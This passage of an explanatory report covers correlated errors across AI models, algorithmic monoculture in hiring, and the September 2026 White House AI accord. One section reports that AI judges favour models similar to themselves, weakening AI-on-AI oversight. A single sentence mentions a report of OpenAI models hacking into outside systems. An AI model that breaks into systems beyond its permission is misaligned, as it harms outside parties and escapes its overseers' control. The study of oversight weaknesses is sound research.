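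Kim and colleagues measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models were choosing among the wrong options at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions have nine wrong options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

They then estimated how much various features of a pair raise this rate:

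| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | not available |
| Both models well above average in accuracy | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

"Well above average" here means one standard deviation above average. On Helm, accuracy mattered about six times as much as sharing a developer, so two strong models from rival companies would usually make more similar errors than two average models from the same company. Businesses mostly want strong models, so the models they are likely to pair are also the most likely to make similar errors.

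Models from different companies can also make very similar mistakes. One model from Google and one from the software company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although neither company had announced any connection between the models.

Some of the agreement comes from flawed test questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined questions on which all 37 models tested were marked wrong, and found some where nearly every model chose the same option because the question was flawed. This may explain part of the link between accuracy and agreement. As models improve, they make fewer real mistakes, so flawed questions make up a growing share of the remaining errors.

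### When one model marks another's work

Shared errors are a particular problem for AI safety because developers increasingly use models to check other models. If both models make the same error, the check won't catch it.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied this with a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate are both right on 81% of questions, so plain agreement would make them look alike. The measure removes the agreement that chance would produce:

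Similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The measure is 0 for models that agree only as often as their accuracy predicts and 1 for models that always agree. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability each model assigns to each option, so a confident choice counts for more than a near tie.

Nine models then graded other models' written answers to thousands of questions, without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. For example, a large Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a large Llama model's, even though the Llama model, made by Meta, scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the small Qwen model 41%. Across all the judges, the link between similarity and marks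 remained after Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, and Goel and colleagues don't claim to have found the cause. A clean experiment would require making a model less similar to others without changing its abilities, which nobody has yet done.

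### Why the baseline matters

Kim and colleagues' figure of 33% for chance agreement between two models that both get a four-option question wrong is correct only if all three wrong answers are equally tempting, and often they aren't. Suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia and offers Canberra, Sydney, Perth and Darwin. A model that gets it wrong will probably say Sydney. If 80% of wrong answers are Sydney, 10% Perth and 10% Darwin, two models that err independently choose the same wrong answer 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 66% of the time.

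The 60% on Helm is almost double the first baseline of 33% but below the second. Real questions vary, so the true baseline for Helm is probably between the two, and the comparison with 33% overstates how similar the models are.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, deal with this by setting the baseline question by question. For each pair among their 38 models, they use the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question coincide. Their measure also covers a wider set of questions. It takes all comparisons in which at least one of the two models is wrong, and gives the share in which both choose the same wrong answer. With p and q as the two models' error rates and h as the average chance that two wrong answers coincide, the rate expected under independence is

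Expected rate = [pq ÷ (p + q − pq)] × h

Suppose two models answer 100 questions and each gets 20 wrong. They are both wrong on 10, and on six of those they give the same wrong answer. At least one model is wrong on 30 questions, so the measured rate is 6 ÷ 30 = 20%. If every question is like the one about Australia and the models make errors independently, the expected rate is (0.04 ÷ 0.36) × 0.66, or about 7%. The measured rate is much higher because both models are wrong on 10 questions, when independence would give only four. When both are wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time, slightly less than the expected 66%.

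This baseline hides errors that all 38 models share. If they have all learned the same falsehood, the other 36 will give that answer as often as the pair does, so the correction removes that agreement from the pair's score. A corrected score of zero therefore means that the pair agrees on wrong answers no more than usual, but the two models' errors may still not be independent.

The uncorrected rate is better for estimating harm. If two models give a hospital the same wrong dose, the patient is in the same danger whether or not most other models would have given it too. The corrected rate is more useful for deciding whether to change the backup. If the question itself causes every model to err, a different backup model won't help, and the hospital needs a reliable database or a pharmacist instead.

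### Predicting which models fail together

A buyer would like to know before an important decision which models are likely to share mistakes. Tieman and Markou tried to predict this from how models write. They gave all 38 models 100 open-ended prompts, then used file compression to compare the responses. A compression program saves space by finding patterns, so two responses with similar patterns take up less space together than apart. If C is the compressed size and xy is one response followed by the other, the distance between responses x and y is

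Distance = [C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)] ÷ the larger of C(x) and C(y)

If two responses compress to 1,000 bytes each and to 1,400 together, the distance between them is 0.4. Length and the mix of characters also affect this number, so Tieman and Markou repeated the calculation with the characters in random order and removed the part of the distance that the scrambled text could account for. The remainder, which they call inferred generative-process diversity, reflects the order of the text within the responses. Their theory is that models that build their answers in similar ways will fail in similar ways.

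Models with less similar writing patterns shared fewer wrong answers on all ten sets of test questions, after adjusting for accuracy and for how similar the responses were in meaning. The average correlation was −0.22, which accounts for only about 5% of the remaining variation. With two stronger methods of measuring meaning, the correlation shrank to −0.13 and −0.11.

Even a weakly predictive measure of diversity can help to choose a group of models. Tieman and Markou picked the 200 most diverse of all 501,942 possible groups of five and compared them with equally accurate groups. Under majority vote, the diverse groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers (11.4 per 100 questions, compared with 12.7) and slightly more correct ones (72.4, compared with 71.6). The models came from 20 providers but differed little by this measure, which probably limited the gain.

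### Training on one another's output

Models can also become more alike over time. Much new web text comes from AI, and developers collect web text to train the next generation of models. A model that trains on its own output gradually loses rare facts and phrases and cannot recover them. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether several dissimilar models resist this loss better than one.

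Hodel and West took a fixed amount of text from Wikipedia and divided it equally among one, two, four or 16 copies of a small language model, so that each copy learned from a different part. Every copy then generated new text. They pooled and shuffled this text, divided it equally again, and trained the copies on it. They repeated this for ten rounds and measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text that was not in their training data.

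A single model did best at first because it had all the text, but it got worse quickly. The group of 16 started badly, since each copy had only a sixteenth of the text, and then improved. The single model had the best average performance to date for only the first two or three rounds, and the group of four had the best average over all ten. In a longer run of 20 rounds, the best group size was larger still. The productive grasses on Holling's ranches likewise did best early on but worse over a longer period.

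The experiment does not show that there should be four AI developers. Its models differed because they learned from separate texts, while real developers train on much of the same web, so three companies might provide little more diversity than one. Each extra model in the experiment also left less text for the others. Companies can all copy the same web pages, so adding a company instead duplicates the expense of training.

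Hodel and West used models with 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns) and also tried larger versions, up to about 350 million. In the larger versions, single models deteriorated more and diversity helped more, which is encouraging for the theory. But this was only a threefold increase in size, and leading models probably have trillions of parameters, thousands of times more than the models tested. Developers also filter their data and keep old human writing. Diversity still helped when Hodel and West replaced a tenth of the generated text with real text in each round, but developers may use a much higher share. The experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but it doesn't establish how fast it would affect leading models or whether it would affect them at all.

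### What a second company's model buys

Adding a model from another company protects against outages much better than against wrong answers. A rough estimate, which assumes the Memphis failure stopped both Claude and Grok, is that 3% of their downtime had a common cause. Models from different companies appear to share a much larger fraction of their wrong answers, though the fraction varies with the task.

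Suppose a company has 1,000 cases, each of its two models gets 100 of them wrong, and staff review every case on which the models disagree. The rows with overlapping errors assume that both models are wrong on the same 50 cases. When there are four options, these rows also assume that the models give the same wrong answer in 60% of those 50 cases, as on Helm.

| | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Main model's errors revealed | Cases to review |
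|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, four options | 10 | 3 | 97 | 187 |
| Overlapping errors, four options | 50 | 30 | 70 | 120 |
| Overlapping errors, yes or no | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| The same model twice | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The second model is still useful when errors overlap, because it reveals 50 to 70 of the main model's 100 mistakes. But a company that assumed the models' errors were independent would expect three undetected errors on the four-option task and get 30. Errors are harder to detect in yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, because two models that are both wrong must give the same answer.

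Combining models can help less in specialised fields. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Weak models in the vote explain part of that gap. Still, for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, so voting often produced a wrong answer even when some model had the right one.

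Forecasts show a similar problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the variance formula used for the corn blight, averaging three forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 cuts error variance by 15%, compared with 53% at a correlation of 0.2. The human figures come from other research, and a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, so the gap may be smaller when humans and models answer the same questions.

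The errors of different models are sometimes only weakly correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.24 between the errors of different models used as judges. Two versions of one model, trained the same way from different random starting points, had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39. Adding the second version was worth only about a tenth of an independent judge, so a different model is usually a better second judge than another version of the same model.

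The company that made a model is a poor guide to whether its errors will differ from another model's. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that, contrary to its hypothesis, a checker from Google's Gemma family shared at least as many errors with a Qwen model as another Qwen model did. Replacing the original judge with a second stage of checking raised accuracy by 10 points where the two had the least similar errors, but by only 3 where they had the most similar. That comparison covered only six set-ups, but *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) also found that independent errors matter. When a statistical method learned how to combine 15 models, the weight it gave each one depended more on how independent the model's errors were than on how accurate it was.

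A buyer can check whether two models make different mistakes by running both on a few hundred past cases whose correct answers it knows. It then counts how often the second model is right when the first is wrong. The cases should include unusual ones, because Nogueira and colleagues found that programs failed together even more often on extreme inputs than on ordinary ones.

The buyer also has to decide what happens when the models disagree. The Swedish signals turned red, which was safe whichever program was wrong. A bank can hold a loan application until a person has reviewed it, but an AI agent that has to answer a customer within seconds may have no equally safe option. If its software simply picks one of the two answers, nobody acts on the warning of a possible mistake.

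## Hiring: when many employers use the same screening model

An employer that screens job applicants with AI can check the model's choices against its own records, but it can't see whether other employers are turning down the same people. If employers all use the same model, or models that make similar mistakes, the same misjudgement can shut someone out of a whole job market. The software keeps running normally, so nobody gets an alert. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers using one algorithm.

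### Two firms and three applicants

Employers can be worse off when they share a model, even one that is more accurate than the methods it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* for two firms that each hire one person. Each firm can rank the applicants by its own private method or use a vendor's algorithm. Private rankings err independently, but the vendor's algorithm gives both firms the same one. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available.

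Suppose applicants A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. In one version of the model, the chance of a ranking depends on d, the number of pairs it puts in the wrong order:

Chance of a ranking = (1 ÷ φᵈ) ÷ Z

Here φ measures accuracy, and Z is the sum of 1 ÷ φᵈ over all six possible rankings. If φ is 2 for the private methods, each produces the correct order 38% of the time. If φ is 2.2 for the vendor's algorithm, it does so 41% of the time. Working through every combination gives the average value of each firm's hire:

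| Rankings used | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both private | 1.241 | 1.241 | 2.483 |
| Firm 1 shared, Firm 2 private | 1.282 | 1.227 | 2.509 |
| Both shared | 1.239 | 1.239 | 2.478 |

Each firm does better using the vendor's ranking, whatever the other firm does. So both buy it, and both end up slightly worse off than if they had kept their private rankings. If the shared ranking puts A, the best applicant, last, both firms miss A, which happens 12.4% of the time. With private rankings, the second firm often hires A when the first doesn't, and both miss A only 11.6% of the time.

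The loss here is only 0.2%, and it occurs only if the vendor's algorithm is slightly better than the private methods. If φ is below about 2.14, at least one firm would keep its private method. If φ is above about 2.22, sharing improves the total. Kleinberg and Raghavan found a loss of about 4% in another example, and under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that results can improve drastically if firms adapt by choosing strategically whom to interview instead of following the shared ranking.

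The quality of the average hire is therefore a fairly weak reason to worry about monoculture, but the effect on applicants is a separate question.

### Measuring rejection by everyone

If ten employers each reject half of their applicants independently, about one applicant in 1,000 gets ten rejections (0.5¹⁰ = 1/1,024). If all ten make identical decisions, half of applicants get ten rejections. Each employer's rejection rate is the same in both cases, so an audit of one employer would not reveal the difference.

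Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a measure of this effect, which they call outcome homogenization:

Outcome homogenization = share of people whom everyone rejects ÷ share expected if decisions were independent

The measure divides the share of applicants rejected by every employer by the share expected if the employers decided independently. The expected share is the product of the employers' rejection rates. A ratio of 1 means that applicants are rejected everywhere only as often as chance predicts. If ten employers all reject the same half of an applicant pool, the observed share is 1/2 and the expected share is 1/1,024, so the ratio is 512.

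The ratio can mislead when rejection rates differ, so the number of people affected also matters. If ten employers each reject 90% of applicants, independent decisions leave 35% rejected by all ten, and identical decisions leave 90%. The ratio is only 2.6, but identical decisions shut out 551 more applicants in every 1,000, compared with 499 more in the first case.

The 2022 paper also tested whether shared components cause the problem. In the first experiments, small models predicted facts about people in credit and census records, such as whether they had a job or health insurance. In some sets, the models all learned from the same examples, and in others, each model learned from separate examples drawn from the same source. Sharing examples generally made the models fail the same people more often, although error rates were nearly identical in both kinds of sets. The effect was much stronger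 for individuals than for racial groups, so a check that only compares groups could miss it.

The results for foundation models, large models that developers adapt to many tasks, were mixed. When models predicted whether celebrities in photographs were wearing earrings or necklaces, those trained from scratch failed on the same people more often than those built on a shared foundation model. Bommasani and colleagues had expected the opposite, that more sharing would produce more homogeneous failures. The shared model had learned from a much wider range of images, which may have kept the models built on it from picking up quirks of the celebrity photographs. How developers adapted the foundation model also mattered. For both images and text, leaving it unchanged and training a simple classifier on top produced more homogeneous failures than retraining all of it. These tests were far from hiring,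 but they show that models built on a shared foundation model don't necessarily share its failures.

Commercial systems show a more consistent pattern. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined services from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon that recognised spoken commands, facial expressions, or the sentiment of a text. On each of the eleven sets of test data, all three services failed on the same input more often than they would have if their errors were independent. On one set of spoken digits, all three were wrong 12.9% of the time, whereas independent errors at the same rates would have produced 2.7%.

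Improvements fixed few of the cases that every service got wrong. When one service improved, these cases made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed but only 10% of those it did fix. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's sentiment service corrected 78 of them on one test and introduced 78 new ones.

A ratio above 1 doesn't prove that shared technology is to blame, because some cases are hard for everyone. Toups and colleagues calculated that difficulty alone could explain the results only if about a quarter of cases were around 3.5 times as hard as average, which seems high. But human experts also fail together. On 656 images of skin lesions, two dermatologists' results were even more homogeneous than those of two AI models. It is therefore fairer to compare a shared hiring model with real recruiters, who may share prejudices and look for the same qualifications, than with perfectly independent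 ones.

### Four million applications through one vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, is the largest study of deployed hiring algorithms. It uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants by having them play online games. The records cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

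The games measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in a role from randomly chosen people in its database. Applicants who scored below 0.5 were marked "do not recommend", which the study treats as a rejection because employers rarely consider such applications further. On average, 42% of applications got this result. Positions often shared a model, though only 42 models served more than one employer. But pymetrics kept an applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them for later applications, so even different models scored an applicant using much the same data.

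Among people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If every position independently rejected 42% of applicants, about 3% would have got none. Among those who applied for ten, 4% got none, compared with 0.02% by the same rough calculation. The second gap is proportionally larger but less reliable, because only 522 people applied for exactly ten positions, about 21 of whom got no recommendation, while almost 36,000 applied for four. Using each position's own rejection rate, Bommasani and colleagues found that more people were rejected for every position they applied for than independence predicted, at every number of applications tested.

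For the study, pymetrics also ran its models on applicants who had never applied for the jobs in question. Of 939 people, even the least successful passed 52 of the 495 models. But nobody applies for every job, and when the simulation drew only on jobs connected by shared applicants, people needed 25 applications to reduce their chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if rejections were independent.

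To compare this with ordinary hiring, Bommasani and colleagues used an experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Total rejections were about as common there as they would be if the companies had decided independently. But Kline and colleagues had designed the applications to be about equally appealing, which removes one of the main reasons why separate employers would agree. Real applicants vary in ability, so some excess of total rejections would probably appear even if every employer used its own recruiters. The pymetrics data can't show how much, because they contain no separate measure of whether an applicant would have done the job well.

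The study's evidence on race doesn't depend on that comparison. American regulators check whether a group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the most successful group's. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from white applicants, which passes this test. When Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, 10.6% of positions failed it for Black applicants, and those positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. Pooling a vendor's results across many employers can therefore hide unfairness in some of its models.

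None of this measures how concentrated the market for hiring tools is. Fortune (2026) repeats the study's figure that more than 60% of the Fortune 100 used the vendor HireVue in May 2023. The 2022 paper put the share at over 30% in 2021. These figures count companies that use HireVue at all, so they don't show what share of applications it screens.

### Ten developers, similar choices

Employers increasingly use language models to screen applicants' CVs. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested ten such models, each from a different developer. They gave each model a job advertisement and two candidates, and had it choose which one to interview. The candidates were fictional, but their skills and careers followed patterns in American data across 76 occupations. The researchers varied one candidate's name and graduation date to suggest a different race, gender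 or age.

A candidate counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the rival most of the time. If each model had chosen independently, with even odds, about 1.1% of candidates would have been excluded. The actual share was 5.6% with the models' base versions, which were trained only to predict text, and 17.3% after post-training, in which developers train a model to follow instructions and give useful answers.

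Much of the increase probably came from more accurate assessment of candidates. After post-training, the candidates' qualifications explained 16.5% of the variation in the models' choices, up from 9.3%. Models that all identify the stronger candidate will all reject the weaker one. But post-training also made eight of the ten models less favourable to older applicants. Among the post-trained models, the exclusion rate was 20.1% for candidates over 40 and 14.5% for younger ones.

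The 17.3% is probably too high for real job markets, because all ten models compared a candidate with the same rival. Ten real employers would have different sets of applicants, and someone who loses to a strong rival at one firm may face weaker ones at the next. The models were also small enough to run on a single chip, and none was a leading commercial model. Even so, the result is evidence against the assumption that employers who buy from different developers will make independent decisions.

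### The case for a shared ranking

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that the fear of exclusion is mostly mistaken. (Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 model.) If 100 people apply for 90 jobs and every job gets filled, ten end up without work whether the employers use one algorithm or 90. A shared ranking doesn't shut out everyone the first firm rejects, because the next firm hires the runner-up. If two firms each hire one of three applicants and every ranking is equally likely, each applicant has a one in three chance of ending up jobless, whether or not the firms share a ranking.

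This is right if the number of jobs is fixed and employers work down a list until they fill them. It is less convincing when the screening uses a fixed pass mark, as pymetrics did, because an employer may then leave a vacancy open or recruit elsewhere. It also fits loans poorly. A bank can lend to everyone who qualifies, so a shared mistake can reduce the total number of loans.

Even with a fixed number of jobs, the same people might lose out every year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a good algorithm changes its rankings as people gain experience, and that separate algorithms can also reject the same person repeatedly. That is possible, but long unemployment can itself make someone look like a worse candidate. If an algorithm marks people down for career gaps, one mistaken rejection early on could lead to many more.

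A more accurate shared model can also reject fewer people wrongly. Suppose separate recruiters each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants, independently of one another, while a shared model wrongly rejects 5%. Out of 1,000 qualified people, this is how many would be turned down everywhere they applied:

| Employers each person applies to | Separate recruiters | Shared model |
|---|---|---|
| One | 200 | 50 |
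| Two | 40 | 50 |
| Three | 8 | 50 |

The shared model makes a quarter as many mistakes in every row, but from the second row on, more applicants are wrongly rejected by every employer. Recruiters who share prejudices would do worse than the table suggests. Bias in the shared model is also easier to correct, because a regulator that finds it has only one model to fix.

Applicants who get jobs can gain from a shared ranking too. Peng and Garg's *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023) models a market where applicants prefer different employers. Suppose 1,000 people apply to two firms with 300 jobs each, and half prefer each firm. With a shared ranking, the top 600 get offers from both firms, so all of them can take their first choice. If the two firms' rankings are unrelated, 600 people still get jobs, but only about 368 get their first choice, because the other 232 have an offer only from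 the firm they like less.

In the same model, separate rankings also have an advantage. Hedden and Raghavan explain that if many firms make independent errors, and those errors meet certain assumptions, the people hired are almost certain to be the best applicants. But separate rankings also favour people who can send more applications.

### Randomness, more vendors and second assessments

One proposed remedy is to make some decisions by lottery. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) argues that everyone with a claim to a scarce good should have some chance of getting it, even if others have stronger claims. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this is fairer when some applicants are better qualified, and think that simply choosing those with the strongest claims may be fair.

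How much a lottery helps depends on who enters it. Suppose ten employers use the same scores and each accepts the top 500 of 1,000 applicants. Each could instead accept the top 400 and hold its own lottery for 100 more places among the next 200. The number of applicants rejected by all ten would fall from 500 to about 400. The expected quality of those accepted would drop only slightly, because the model gives people near the pass mark almost the same score. But the lottery doesn't help good applicants whom the model wrongly scores too low to enter it.

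Employers could reach those people by also considering one in 20 rejected applicants at random. Someone rejected by all ten would then have a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of being considered by at least one, and each employer would have 25 more people to consider. Each employer would also learn how often its model rejects good candidates. The employers would have to draw separately, because if the vendor made one draw for all of them, anyone not picked would still be rejected everywhere.

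Using several vendors helps less than one might expect. Here is the number of people whom all ten employers reject, if each vendor rejects half of 1,000 applicants and gives the same answer to all its clients:

| Vendors | Rejected by all, if vendors decide independently |
|---|---|
| One | 500 |
| Two, with five employers each | 250 |
| Five, with two employers each | 31 |
| Ten, with one employer each | 1 |

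With two vendors, a quarter of applicants are still left with nothing, and Bone and colleagues' results suggest that ten vendors using similar language models would do much worse than the last row shows. Vendors are more likely to differ if they collect different evidence, for example if one uses CVs and another uses work samples. Bone and colleagues also suggest that firms use their own post-training data instead of common public datasets. Hedden and Raghavan raise the possibility of averaging several algorithms' scores, which could be more accurate than using any one of them. They are unsure whether this is feasible, and it would bring back a single ranking for everyone.

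A right to a second assessment is the most direct way to help someone a model has misjudged. In the earlier example, the shared model rejected 50 qualified people. If all of them asked for a review by an independent recruiter who makes mistakes 20% of the time, ten would still be without an offer. If the recruiter saw the model's score and simply followed it in half the cases, 30 would still be without one. A second assessment by the same vendor might change nothing, particularly if it reused the same game results.

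Reviews also take time. A position in the pymetrics data received about 2,400 applications on average, so roughly 1,000 rejected applicants per position could ask for a review, which would take about 170 hours at ten minutes each. An employer could reduce the work by reviewing only people whom other employers had also rejected, but it doesn't know who they are. The vendor may know, since pymetrics gave each applicant a single ID across all its clients. A regulator could require vendors to offer a different kind of assessment after, say, five rejections in a row. If each position rejected 42% of applicants, only about 1.3% would be rejected five times in a row by chance. If each employer uses a different vendor, someone would have to link applicants' records across companies, which privacy rules can make difficult or impossible.

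## The argument for few developers: the White House accord of September 2026

A regulator can correct a biased hiring model more easily if there is only one vendor. Similarly, if only a few companies can build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models, inspectors have few places to watch, and an agreement among those companies covers most of the danger. The White House accord of September 2026 depends on there being so few developers.

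### Six signatures and five deadlines

On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

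- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives the reports.

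Mark Zuckerberg of Meta drafted the accord after a conversation at a state dinner, and the executives agreed to it over lunch at the White House the following week, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). The accord created no legal duties, penalties or timetable, though Trump called it "morally binding". Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has argued for slower development, called it only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

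The timetable came on 3 December, when the companies met the government's AI task force. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, had reported in October that the task force had adopted its charter. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates:

| What each company agreed to do | By the end of |
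|---|---|
| set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| engage an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| publish a schedule for introducing technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | January 2027 |
| try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance | January 2027 |

The checks are weak so far. The companies have to hire auditors a month before they are required to have any minimum standards. Those standards are internal, so an auditor may judge a company by rules the company wrote. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. If all six companies hired the same auditing firm, they would also share its blind spots.

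The government can also test models itself, but only if developers agree. Under an executive order of June 2026, officials may get access to a new model for up to 30 days before its release, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* notes that the order doesn't let the government stop a launch. In August, officials settled a testing framework with the largest developers. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had still not published the framework. Smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

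The six companies could agree over lunch partly because there were only six of them. Six companies form 15 pairs in which one might distrust or undercut the other, while the sixty or so seed companies that Iowa farmers sued after the corn blight form about 1,770. Menlo also estimates that three of the six signatories receive about 95% of company spending on model APIs. In most industries, it would be hard to cover so much of the market with so few signatures.

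But the accord's coverage has gaps. Every signatory is American, and The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump turned down calls for cooperation with China. Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch but didn't sign. Both own large data centres, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing from them. Microsoft has at least agreed, along with Google and xAI, to let the Commerce Department test early versions of its models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

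### What fewer developers make easier

The case for few developers is strongest for failures where one is enough to cause a disaster. If a thief steals the weights of a dangerous model (the numbers it learned in training), it doesn't help that other developers kept theirs safe. An outage is the opposite, because one working supplier can still serve at least some customers. Suppose each developer has a 10% chance of a serious failure in a given year, and the failures are independent:

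| Developers | Chance that at least one fails | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 1% |
| 3 | 27% | 0.1% |
| 6 | 47% | 0.0001% |

The middle column applies to theft, and the last column applies to a total loss of service. Three developers would each have to cut their risk of theft from 10% to 3.5% to be as safe together as one developer at 10%. If one method of attack works on every developer or on none, both columns stay at 10% however many developers there are. Extra developers then provide no backup, but they also don't increase the risk of theft.

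With fewer developers, each could also spend more on safety. Suppose six companies each spend $100 million a year testing their models for dangerous abilities. A single developer with the same total budget could test one model six times as thoroughly. But it might not, because a company without rivals may face less pressure to prove its product is safe.

Competition can also push companies to release models before they finish testing them. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking into outside systems. Competition could explain why they did so, but the report as Basu describes it doesn't establish this.

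Inspection is easier too, and concentration among chip suppliers helps with this as much as concentration among developers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms because large data centres are hard to hide, regulators can count chips, suppliers can refuse to sell them, and very few companies make them.

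For example, a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in practice. To finish such a training run in a month, a developer would need roughly 100,000 H100s. If they used as much power per chip as the Colossus 1 data centre, they would draw around 140 megawatts, which would be difficult to conceal from an electricity company.

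This method lets a regulator watch many developers without reducing their number. It works less well once a model exists, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Training methods also improve, so a fixed threshold misses increasingly capable models. Sastry and colleagues warn that badly designed controls on computing could themselves threaten privacy and concentrate power.

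### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

A developer can also withhold a dangerous model, and this works best when few others could release something similar. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its new Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model was so good at hacking. It gave access to selected organisations instead, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers had comparable tools. The restriction gave defenders about two months before Anthropic launched a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use in June, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

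Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in Mythos's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. So Anthropic had some grounds for caution, though the benefit to defenders is harder to judge. Anthropic's lead over its closest rival was probably shorter than seven months. According to Mondaq, the June executive order responded to concerns about both Mythos and a cyber model from OpenAI.

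The more companies reach the same level of capability, the less likely it is that all of them will show restraint. If each of six developers has an independent 90% chance of holding back a dangerous model, the chance that all of them do is only 53%. With three it is 73%, and with two it is 81%. Anthropic and OpenAI both withheld their methods when they announced weaknesses in internet cryptography in December, which is an encouraging example of restraint by two companies. It is less clear that six companies in several countries would have done the same.

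But when a single company withholds a model, it also decides who gets protection. The organisations Anthropic selected could use Mythos to search their software for flaws, while everyone else had to wait. That may have been a sensible choice in April, but it gave one company a power that people normally expect a public authority to have.

### A single Western project

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, considers having only one developer of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. The government could merge the existing projects or shut down all but the leading one. Hadshar and Davidson are very unsure, but their best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good.

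They accept that a single project would probably be harder to steal from, since it could have more money and government-level protection. But it would also be a more valuable target, so attacks might be more serious and come earlier. A very large project might have more people and buildings to secure than several smaller ones combined. The government could also require strong security at several companies, which would keep much of the benefit without a merger.

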